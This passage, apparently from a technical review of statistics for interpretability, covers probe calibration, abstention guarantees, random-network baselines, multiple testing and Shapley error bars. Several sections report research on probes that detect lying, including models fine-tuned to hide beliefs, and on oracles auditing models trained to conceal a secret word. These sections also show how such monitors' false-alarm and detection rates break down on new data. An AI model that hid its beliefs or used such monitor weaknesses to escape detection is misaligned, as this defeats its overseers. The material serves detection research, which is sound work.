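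The problem shrinks with large validation sets. If 2,000 examples lie above a fixed cut-off and the probe predicts 90% of them correctly, the lower bound is almost 89%. But choosing the lowest cut-off that passes tends to leave the observed accuracy only just above 90%, so the true accuracy will often be below 90%. Most of Ashok and May's test results reached the target, but accuracy fell to 84% in the hardest format test, where the probe predicts whether the model will produce valid JSON. A shortfall like this is unsurprising when the cut-off is chosen this way.

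### Controlling the error rate among answers

The quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{P(\text{answered and wrong})}{P(\text{answered})}.$$

Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, comes close to limiting the error rate among answered inputs. As *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) presents it, the method chooses a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next input below a limit. If the loss is 1 for "answered and wrong" and 0 otherwise, this limits only the probability that the next input is answered wrongly, which is the numerator of that error rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes the guarantee as covering the risk among the outputs a system emits, but the standard theorem does not establish this.

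Bounding the ratio is harder, partly because the denominator is also an estimate, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes. Another reason, given in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), is that the standard theorem needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The error rate among answers can move either way. When a lower threshold lets in one more answer, the rate falls if that answer is right and rises if it is wrong.

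Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and others, avoids this difficulty by testing each cut-off separately. The hypothesis is that the error rate among answers exceeds the target, say 10%. If the calibration examples are independent, the number of errors among $m$ answered examples is binomial, so the researcher can compute how likely so few errors would be at a true rate of 10%. The cut-off passes if that probability is at most 5%. This takes 29 answers with no errors, 46 with one error, or 61 with two, so 18 correct answers out of 20 are not enough.

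Testing many cut-offs requires a correction. Dividing the 5% among 200 cut-offs raises the minimum from 29 error-free answers to 79. An option that needs fewer examples is to test the cut-offs in an order fixed in advance, usually from strict to lenient, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad cut-off only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily along the sequence. If the first cut-off is very strict, it lets through too few examples to pass, and the procedure stops at once. Separate data can help to choose the starting point.

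The result is the guarantee that Ashok and May wanted: with 95% probability over calibration sets, at most 10% of the probe's answers are wrong on new inputs from the same population. To meet this guarantee, the probe answers less often.

Learn then Test doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it does need scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) therefore evaluate probes by their error rate averaged over all levels of abstention. Their probe uses the change each layer's MLP makes to the activation. It beat the model's own highest probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, though some of the gains were tiny.

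Other methods give related guarantees. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) decides which inputs to accept, then builds prediction sets with guaranteed coverage on those. The rejected inputs get no guarantee and go to a person or a stronger model. With two labels, the set for an accepted input can contain both, so coverage is not the same as accuracy. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) works with a batch of new inputs and bounds the expected average loss among those it selects. The bound holds on average over batches, so the loss in a particular batch can exceed it.

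Xu and colleagues choose how often a language model should answer and then bound its accuracy when it does. They compute an uncertainty score for each of $n$ calibration questions and set the threshold so that the model answers a share $1-\alpha$ of new questions, give or take $1/(n+1)$. If the model gets $c$ calibration questions right and a share of about $1-\beta$ of those fall below the threshold, their bound is

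$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha + 1/(n+1)} \cdot \frac{c}{n}.$$

The derivation treats $c/n$, the accuracy on the calibration set, as the model's true accuracy, and estimates $\beta$ from the same data. Suppose there are 39 calibration questions, the model answers half of new ones, and 20 calibration questions fall below the threshold. If 18 of those 20 answers are right, and 24 of all 39, the formula gives a bound of 84%. The binomial lower bound for the same 18 out of 20 was 72%. The formula subtracts only a little from the observed accuracy among answered questions, so it offers little protection against an unlucky calibration set. It avoids the search in Ashok and May's rule, because the user picks the answering rate without looking at accuracy. Across six datasets, the answers were right 75% of the time on average, more often than with the competing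 methods.

### Probes trained to be calibrated

Another approach is to train the probe so that its probabilities can be taken at face value. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, did this for language models that judge other models' answers. Their linear probe reads the activation at the last token of the judge's output and predicts whether the verdict is correct. Training minimises the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. If the verdict is correct with probability $q$, the expected score is

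$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. The loss function of ordinary logistic regression has the same property, so the Brier score isn't the only route to calibration. In both cases $q$ refers to the population that supplied the training data.

Radharapu and colleagues trained a probe on two large sets of judging tasks and tested it on two benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives the expected calibration error for a judge based on Llama 70B. That error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence.

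| Test data | Confidence stated by the judge | Agreement among 10 sampled verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness tasks, same source as training | 13.1 points | 20.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Preference tasks, same source as training | 12.1 points | 22.3 points | 4.7 points |
| JudgeBench, new | 14.5 points | 22.4 points | 7.7 points |
| RewardBench, new | 4.5 points | 4.1 points | 6.7 points |

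The probe's error roughly tripled between the correctness tasks and JudgeBench, although the probe was still the best of the three methods there. On RewardBench it was the worst. For a smaller, fine-tuned judge, the probe's error on RewardBench was 19.0 points, compared with 0.7 for stated confidence.

RewardBench is easier than the training tasks, so the judges are right more often and the probe's probabilities are too low. The judges are usually overconfident, but their high confidence happens to suit an easy benchmark. If accuracy rose from 70% to 90% and nothing else about correct and incorrect verdicts changed, then by Bayes' rule a verdict that the probe puts at 80% should get 94%. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable where false confidence is costly. That is reasonable, but the probe is cautious here only because it was trained on harder tasks. On a benchmark harder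 than those tasks, the same probe would tend to be overconfident.

### Activation oracles

A probe gives a number for one property chosen in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in words. It is more flexible than a probe, but its errors are harder to spot. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether any measure of confidence separates an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones.

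The researchers used models that they or others had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle receives activations from such a model and has to name the word. Combining 20 words, 100 prompts for the model and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples per method on each of four oracles. The table compares three of the five methods by AUROC, where 0.5 means confidence predicts whether the answer is correct no better than chance.

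| Oracle | Number the oracle writes | Agreement among 20 answers | Forced choice among 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Asking the oracle for a confidence from 0 to 100 was useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Torrielli and colleagues got a somewhat informative measure by instead reading the probabilities that the oracle assigned to five labels from "very low" to "very high".

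Forced choice scores each of the 20 candidate words and picks the most probable. It raised accuracy from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B, because in free text the oracle often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password". But it needs a list that contains the right answer, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the list, so a word can get a high probability even when every candidate is wrong.

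Confidence can also be estimated from the agreement among 20 free answers. At the default sampling temperature, the calibration error of this method ranged from 6 points on one oracle to 18 on another, and Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the temperature. Their standard errors are at most about one point, but accuracy varied roughly tenfold between words, so the effective sample size for predicting results on a new secret is closer to 20 than to 6,000. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, since it stayed the same in almost every resample of the words.

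### Safety probes on new data

Developers want to use probes to flag deception or misuse, usually with a threshold that limits false alarms. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every deceptive response.

An error in setting the threshold can change a result drastically. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce this only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe classifies a response by its average score, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single-token scores, pooled over all calibration responses, so the threshold did not correspond to a false-alarm rate of 1% for responses. With a threshold computed per response, detection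 on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. A binomial interval around the 96% would not have revealed this error.

Even a correctly computed threshold may not hold on other data. Tehabsim and colleagues trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts on four chat models and set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, the rate was between 12% and 26%. Chance variation in a sample of 200 could plausibly explain a rate of up to about 9%. The probes had also been trained on some harmless prompts from the same collection, and they gave its prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the rate back to around 5% or below, but the probes then missed more attacks.

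Lie detectors show a similar pattern, but it varies between models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained detectors on one dataset and used them on another. The detectors transferred reasonably well for Llama models, though they raised more false alarms than detectors trained on the target data. For Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses.

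Cooney and colleagues tested a harder change, from models prompted to lie to models that lie because of their training. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only responses in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest responses left unflagged, which is 0.5 for guessing. The median fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new probe that reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?"

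Part of the first probe's collapse comes from the threshold. Its AUROC fell only to 0.75, so its scores still contained information about lying. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Recalibrating the threshold would therefore help but would not restore the original performance.

Kramár and colleagues also found, when building misuse detectors for Google's Gemini, that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long document. Taking the highest token score avoids this, and their designs based on this idea generalised better. But a maximum over more tokens is more likely to exceed the threshold by chance, so a false-alarm rate measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones. They deliberately used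 test sets that differ from the data used to set thresholds, which makes their reported errors more informative about deployment.

They also let the probe defer to a language model on prompts where the probe's score falls between two thresholds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) similarly combines low-compute probes on Llama 3.3 70B with monitors that need more compute. Learn then Test could certify the error rate on the cases that such a probe classifies without deferring.

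Developers can keep measuring a probe's false alarm rate after deployment, because harmless prompts are plentiful. For example, if the probe raises no alarms on 299 randomly drawn harmless prompts, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The detection rate is much harder to certify. As Cooney and colleagues point out, there are no real examples of the highly capable, misaligned models that matter most, so a binomial interval for the detection rate can only describe substitute models that researchers have prompted or trained to lie.

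## Ruling out chance: random networks and thousands of candidate features

Suppose a probe labels 700 of 1,000 test reviews correctly, and half of the reviews are favourable. The Clopper-Pearson interval for its accuracy runs from about 67% to 73%, well above the 50% expected from coin flips. This alone does not show that the network learned to represent sentiment, because a new probe trained on the activations of the same network with all its weights replaced by random numbers may also get 70% right.

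This can happen because a random network preserves information about its input. It turns each word into a random vector, but it uses the same vector every time the word occurs, so "superb" and "awful" remain distinguishable. The average activation over a review therefore depends on which words the review contains, and the probe learns from labelled examples which words go with favourable reviews. The interval correctly rules out an accuracy of 50%, but to support a claim about what the trained network learned, we need to compare it with a random network.

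### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Neuroscience has a well-known warning about chance findings. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scanned volume into 8,064 small cells, called voxels, and tested each one for extra activity while a photograph was on display. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.) Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

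Chance alone would produce about eight such voxels in 8,064 tests. Noise is also similar in neighbouring voxels, so false positives form clusters that look like anatomy. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. They were mocking a common mistake. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging studies in the 2008 issues of *NeuroImage* had made no such correction.

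Méloux and colleagues named their paper after the salmon and produced a similar result with a language model. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 film-review sentences through it, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment labels. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these, just as it removed the salmon's active voxels. A probe on the same random network would still succeed after the correction, because it does detect sentiment from the words in the input.

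### Explanations that survive randomisation

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised a trained classifier's weights, throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A map that reflects what the model learned should change. For example, the gradient of the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so an explanation based on it changes with the weights. Some popular methods failed the test. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

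Whether a method passes a comparison with a random network depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave visibly different maps for a random one, so it passed. The number of objects probably matters because, in a picture of a single object, a map that only traces edges marks much the same pixels as a map that follows the model's reasoning. The comparison is therefore informative only on inputs where learned and unlearned explanations would differ.

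For probes, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 2. The labels are random, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. If a probe scores 97% at naming parts of speech and 95% on the control task, we can infer little from the 97% about how the network represents grammar, because the probe is flexible enough to attach almost any labels to words.

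The same question arises for SAE features, which researchers often judge by how well a short description predicts when a feature is active. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of the same models. A language model described each feature based on texts where the feature was active, then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks matched the description.

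The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. This fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random networks in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each token's fixed vector with fresh random noise at every occurrence, and the scores fell to about chance. The random networks' high scores therefore required each token to have a consistent vector, but the vector didn't have to be learned.

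Some simple algebra suggests why SAEs find sparse features in random networks. If the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The sparse $z$ is unchanged, and the directions $WD$ replace $D$. Language is sparse, since any given word is absent from most texts, and a random layer can preserve this structure. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

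Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that is not visible in the average score. One feature in an untrained network was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. Features in random networks mostly depended on one or a few tokens like this, in both early and late layers. In trained networks, later features were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of them still matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that SAEs learn something from trained networks, but argue that a high average score cannot show this.

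Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the feature directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature were random and fixed. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted editing of the model's knowledge, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

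The second baseline is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some meaningful direction. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so reaching 0.6 takes a lot of learning. A separate experiment avoided this problem by using artificial data whose true features were known. SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while the fourth recovered 43%.

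### A test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turn the comparison into a formal test. The researcher chooses a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then randomises the network $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis on each random network, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

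The count in the numerator is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same population as the random ones, so its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less would then be at most 5%. Conformal prediction uses the same rank argument, and the "+1" has the same purpose in both.

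The first experiment used linear probes to predict sentiment from the average activation for each of 1,000 film-review sentences at every layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer could their results be distinguished from those on the random networks. The advantage over random networks grew in the later layers.

The part-of-speech probes labelled individual tokens in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common label. This is because random networks preserve the identity of each word, which is already a strong clue to its part of speech ("the" is nearly always a determiner).

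The third experiment used Pythia-160M and asked whether a probe could read the latitude and longitude of a place from the activations for its name. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. In the latest version of the paper, the raw embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which means that a probe could explain 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38. (The figures in the December 2025 preprint contradict each other, because they describe a change from 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease.)

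The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training those layers clearly helped. But Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement over the random baseline as slight. The random networks' scores varied very little, so even a small gain equals many standard deviations. Researchers should therefore report the difference in $R^2$ along with the p-value.

The number of random networks limits how strong the evidence can be. The preprint uses 20, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and only if the trained network outperforms all of them. If one random network does as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. The negative result for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing. The latest version uses 100 random networks, which lowers the minimum to about 0.0099.

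### Which comparison is fair

A *null model* describes the results to expect if there were no real effect. Researchers can build several null models for the same finding, and scoring better than each one supports a different claim.

| What the researcher randomises | What a better score on the real version shows |
|---|---|
| All weights | Training added something somewhere in the network |
| All weights except the embeddings | Training the layers added something beyond the embeddings |
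| The labels, by shuffling them | The activations are related to the labels |
| The label of each word, as in a control task | The probe does more than memorise words |
| The axes of activation space, by rotating it | Individual neurons matter, and not just the space they span |
| The directions of an SAE | Training the SAE found better directions |

Shuffled labels are the weakest comparison for a claim about learning. Shuffling destroys every link between reviews and sentiment, so a probe trained on the real labels will usually do better than one trained on shuffled labels, even on a random network. Shuffled labels are useful for checking that a probe has not merely overfitted, and they take little extra compute because the researcher can reuse the saved activations.

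Randomising all the weights suits a claim about the whole model, because the embeddings are also a product of training. For a claim about layer 8, keeping the trained embeddings is fairer. In the geography experiment, most of what the probe could read was already there before the first layer, so someone who randomised the embeddings too would have credited the layers with all of it.

Random rotations of the activations are a suitable comparison for claims that single neurons have one main function, such as Cammarata's. They are useless as a comparison for a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy.

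A random network should also resemble the trained one in ways that are irrelevant to the claim. Heap and colleagues found that networks at initialization differed more from trained networks than did networks whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They suspect that the overall size of the weights causes this. A researcher who uses a poorly matched random network might mistake a difference in scale for evidence of learned structure.

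A well-matched random network still does some computation, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might describe it correctly. A trained network that does no better than random ones may still use the information in question, because it could rely on the same word-level signals that a random network would pass on. Doing better does not prove that it uses the information either, for the reasons that apply to any probe. Causal methods also need this comparison, because some can find a proposed algorithm in random networks, as a later section discusses.

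### Thousands of features at once

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, and a researcher may test all of them for a link with sentiment. With 32,768 features and a significance threshold of 0.05, about 1,638 would pass by chance even if none were linked to sentiment.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here each feature would need a p-value below 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another, but many real effects don't meet the stricter threshold. The correction is stricter than necessary when tests are strongly correlated, as Bennett and colleagues explain for neighbouring voxels, and SAE features often are strongly correlated.

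The test against random networks requires many networks when the corrected threshold is small. To search BERT's twelve layers with a Bonferroni correction, a researcher needs a p-value below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer networks because it gives a single p-value, but it shows only that some layer beats chance. For 32,768 features, the correction would require 655,359 random networks. An SAE trained on a random network also has no counterpart to a particular feature of the original SAE. Researchers therefore usually test individual features against variation in the inputs and labels.

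Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all findings reported, is less strict. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and reports the first $k$ features, where $q$ is the permitted rate. With 512 features and $q = 0.1$, the 100th smallest p-value needs to be below about 0.0195 for the researcher to report 100 features. Bonferroni at the same level would require 0.0002 from each of them. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence.

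The false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, so a single list of 100 features may contain 25 false ones even when the rate is below 25%. Correlation between features makes such lists more likely, because false findings then tend to occur together.

### Knockoffs as decoy features

Overlapping features cause another difficulty. If one feature is active on "superb" and another on any word of praise, both correlate with sentiment, but the first may add nothing once the second is known. *Knockoffs* test whether a feature adds information beyond the others. For every real feature, the researcher generates a decoy that has the same statistical relationships with the other features, without looking at the labels. If a real feature predicts the labels no better than its decoy, the researcher has no reason to report it.

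Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, made a decoy for each, and trained one classifier on all 1,024 columns. The statistic for feature $j$ is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

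the size of the feature's weight in the classifier minus the size of its decoy's weight.

If a feature adds no information and its decoy is a perfect imitation, either one is equally likely to get the larger weight. The sign of $W_j$ is then a fair coin flip, so the number of useless features above some value $t$ should be about the same as the number below $-t$. The researcher can count the latter and use it to estimate the former. The method sets the threshold at the smallest $t$ for which

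$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

This gave a threshold of 0.158, which 129 features passed. Under the rule, at most 11 decoys could have beaten their features by the same margin, since 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it.

The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its decoy would leave the joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar's decoys match the means and correlations of the features, and would meet this condition if the activations followed a multivariate normal distribution. SAE activations are far from normal because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest statistic was active in only 5.2% of sentences, but its decoy contains continuous random noise, so the decoy is almost never zero, can be negative, and is easy to tell apart from the feature.

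A useless feature can then outscore its decoy. Suppose sentiment depends only on whether feature A is active, and feature B is 1 when A is active and 0 otherwise. B adds no information beyond A. But the classifier multiplies A's activation by a weight and cannot easily represent "active or not" from A alone, so it will give B a large weight. B's decoy matches B's correlations with the other features but not its on-off pattern, so B outscores the decoy and becomes a false discovery.

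Enkhbayar acknowledges the bell-curve approximation in the abstract, but claims in the list of contributions to control the false discovery rate without assuming normality. The method avoids assumptions about how labels depend on features by relying on an accurate model of the features themselves. A researcher could check how much the approximation matters by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a known subset of features, and counting how many selected features lie outside that subset.

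Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations. The method does not support this, because it only limits false findings among the features it selects. If two features are exact copies, neither adds information beyond the other, so the method may select neither. When features are highly redundant, this type of decoy must also be almost identical to the originals, which makes real effects hard to detect.

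Enkhbayar's figures suggest that the method missed some informative features. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. If useless features are equally likely to fall on either side, no more than about 180 of the positive ones should be useless. That leaves at least about 152 informative features, more than the 129 selected, even if every selection was correct. Some useless features will lose to their decoys by chance, which also undermines the claim that features with strongly negative statistics are "actively misleading".

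Enkhbayar reports, as evidence of clear separation, that the selected features' statistics were 5.4 times as large as those of the others. Some of this gap is automatic, because Enkhbayar used the same statistic to select the features. Comparing the top quarter of pure bell-curve noise with the rest in the same way would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also hard to interpret because it was measured on the training sentences.

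Even perfect decoys would not address the random-network problem. A feature that is active only on "superb" could count as a correct discovery under this method, but Heap and colleagues found many single-word features in random transformers. Running the knockoff procedure on a randomised Pythia-70M would show how many of the 129 discoveries depend on training.

### Features that predict and features that act

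Researchers often pick features by correlation and then use them to change a model's behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine whether correlation is a good guide to which features will change behaviour. Their analysis covers any score computed only from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts, including correlations, probe weights and importance tests with false discovery control.

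Such scores can mislead. Suppose two entries of an activation are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry then predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but raising it alone does not change the output. More ordinary prompts would not reveal this, because the two entries never differ on them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on how the model might respond, ordinary prompts cannot determine the effect of pushing activations in a direction in which they do not naturally vary.

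The quantity they recommend instead is the average first-order effect of an intervention,

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes to it, and $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output. One backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it.

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For features that had passed an importance test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the first-order effect of steering was typically 3% to 5% as large as a regression on ordinary prompts implied. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first for the task barely changed that probability, while removing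 the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it only illustrates the problem.

When Guo and colleagues removed single features and the output changed, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression scored below the 50% expected from guessing because they counted a prediction of "no effect" as wrong. Their regression used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for any feature active only on earlier tokens. Regressions that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

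The choice of score also affected which features looked worth using. In every combination of model and task, removing sets of features chosen by gradient changed the output on held-out prompts more than removing sets chosen by correlation or probe weight. The gradient also did better than the importance test on average in three of the four models. However, it predicts effects accurately only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features, so a researcher planning to steer that strongly would need to measure the effect directly.

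## Error bars for attribution scores

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set of examples with known true values. Nobody has such a set for attribution scores, because nobody knows the true contribution of a word such as "superb" to a network's output.

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, note that earlier conformal methods for attribution needed ground-truth explanations for calibration. This ground truth is usually the output of a slower attribution method, so the interval describes how closely a fast method matches a slow one. Some other properties of an explanation have a definite value that is computable with enough time, and researchers can put valid error bars on those.

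### Sampling error in Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a profit among the players who earned it together. In interpretability, the players are usually input features, such as words, but can also be neurons, and the profit is the model's output. If features are revealed to the model one at a time in random order, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed.

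Suppose a review has two informative words, "superb" and "thin". The model's probability that the review is favourable is 0.5 with both words hidden, 0.9 with only "superb" visible, 0.3 with only "thin" visible, and 0.8 with both visible. Revealing "superb" adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives −0.15 for "thin", and the two values add up to 0.3, the difference between 0.8 and 0.5.

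Scoring two words takes only four runs of the model, but an image cut into 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ possible subsets. Researchers therefore draw $M$ random orders and average the changes, which gives a standard error of $s/\sqrt{M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes. For "superb", $s$ is 0.05, so 100 random orders give a 95% interval of about ±0.01 and 400 give about ±0.005. As $M$ grows, the interval narrows toward 0.45.

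A researcher who reports every feature's score needs all the intervals to hold at once. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a bound for $n$ features whose individual changes lie between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of its Shapley value. For 20 words, a probability as the output and 95% confidence, 1,000 orders give a margin of about 0.12. The method in that work also replaces the real output with a trained approximation. This adds up to twice the approximation's largest error, and no number of random orders removes it.

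KernelSHAP, a popular alternative, estimates all the Shapley values with one regression. It runs the model on random subsets of features and fits a linear model to the outputs, with weights chosen so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. The original version had no error bars. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, added them by running several small estimates, measuring the variance between them, and scaling it down in proportion to the total number of samples. They proved that the variance shrinks at this rate for a modified version and observed it for the original. They also suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Pairing each subset with its complement cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about nine.

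Better estimators narrow the interval further. On datasets with at least 30 features, one method in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) had a mean squared error 390 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator, so its errors were roughly 20 times smaller. These errors could be measured because a tree-based method computed the exact values. A Shapley value has a ground truth in this narrow sense, once someone has defined what "hiding" a feature means.

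LIME also fits a linear model, using the network's outputs for many random variations of one input, and takes the coefficients as scores. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) presents Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that give each score a 95% credible interval and estimate how many variations to sample. If the statistical model is right, the score has a 95% probability of lying inside its credible interval, which can't be said of a confidence interval. A LIME interval describes uncertainty about the best linear fit. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so any error in that fit comes from curvature or interactions between features, and a coefficient can have a very narrow interval even when the linear model fits badly.

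Researchers often rank features for the model as a whole by averaging the absolute values of each feature's scores over many inputs. Sampling error biases this average upward. If a feature has no effect but each of its scores has a standard error of 0.02, its average absolute score is about 0.016. Adding more inputs narrows the interval around 0.016 rather than moving it toward zero.

### Testing the winner

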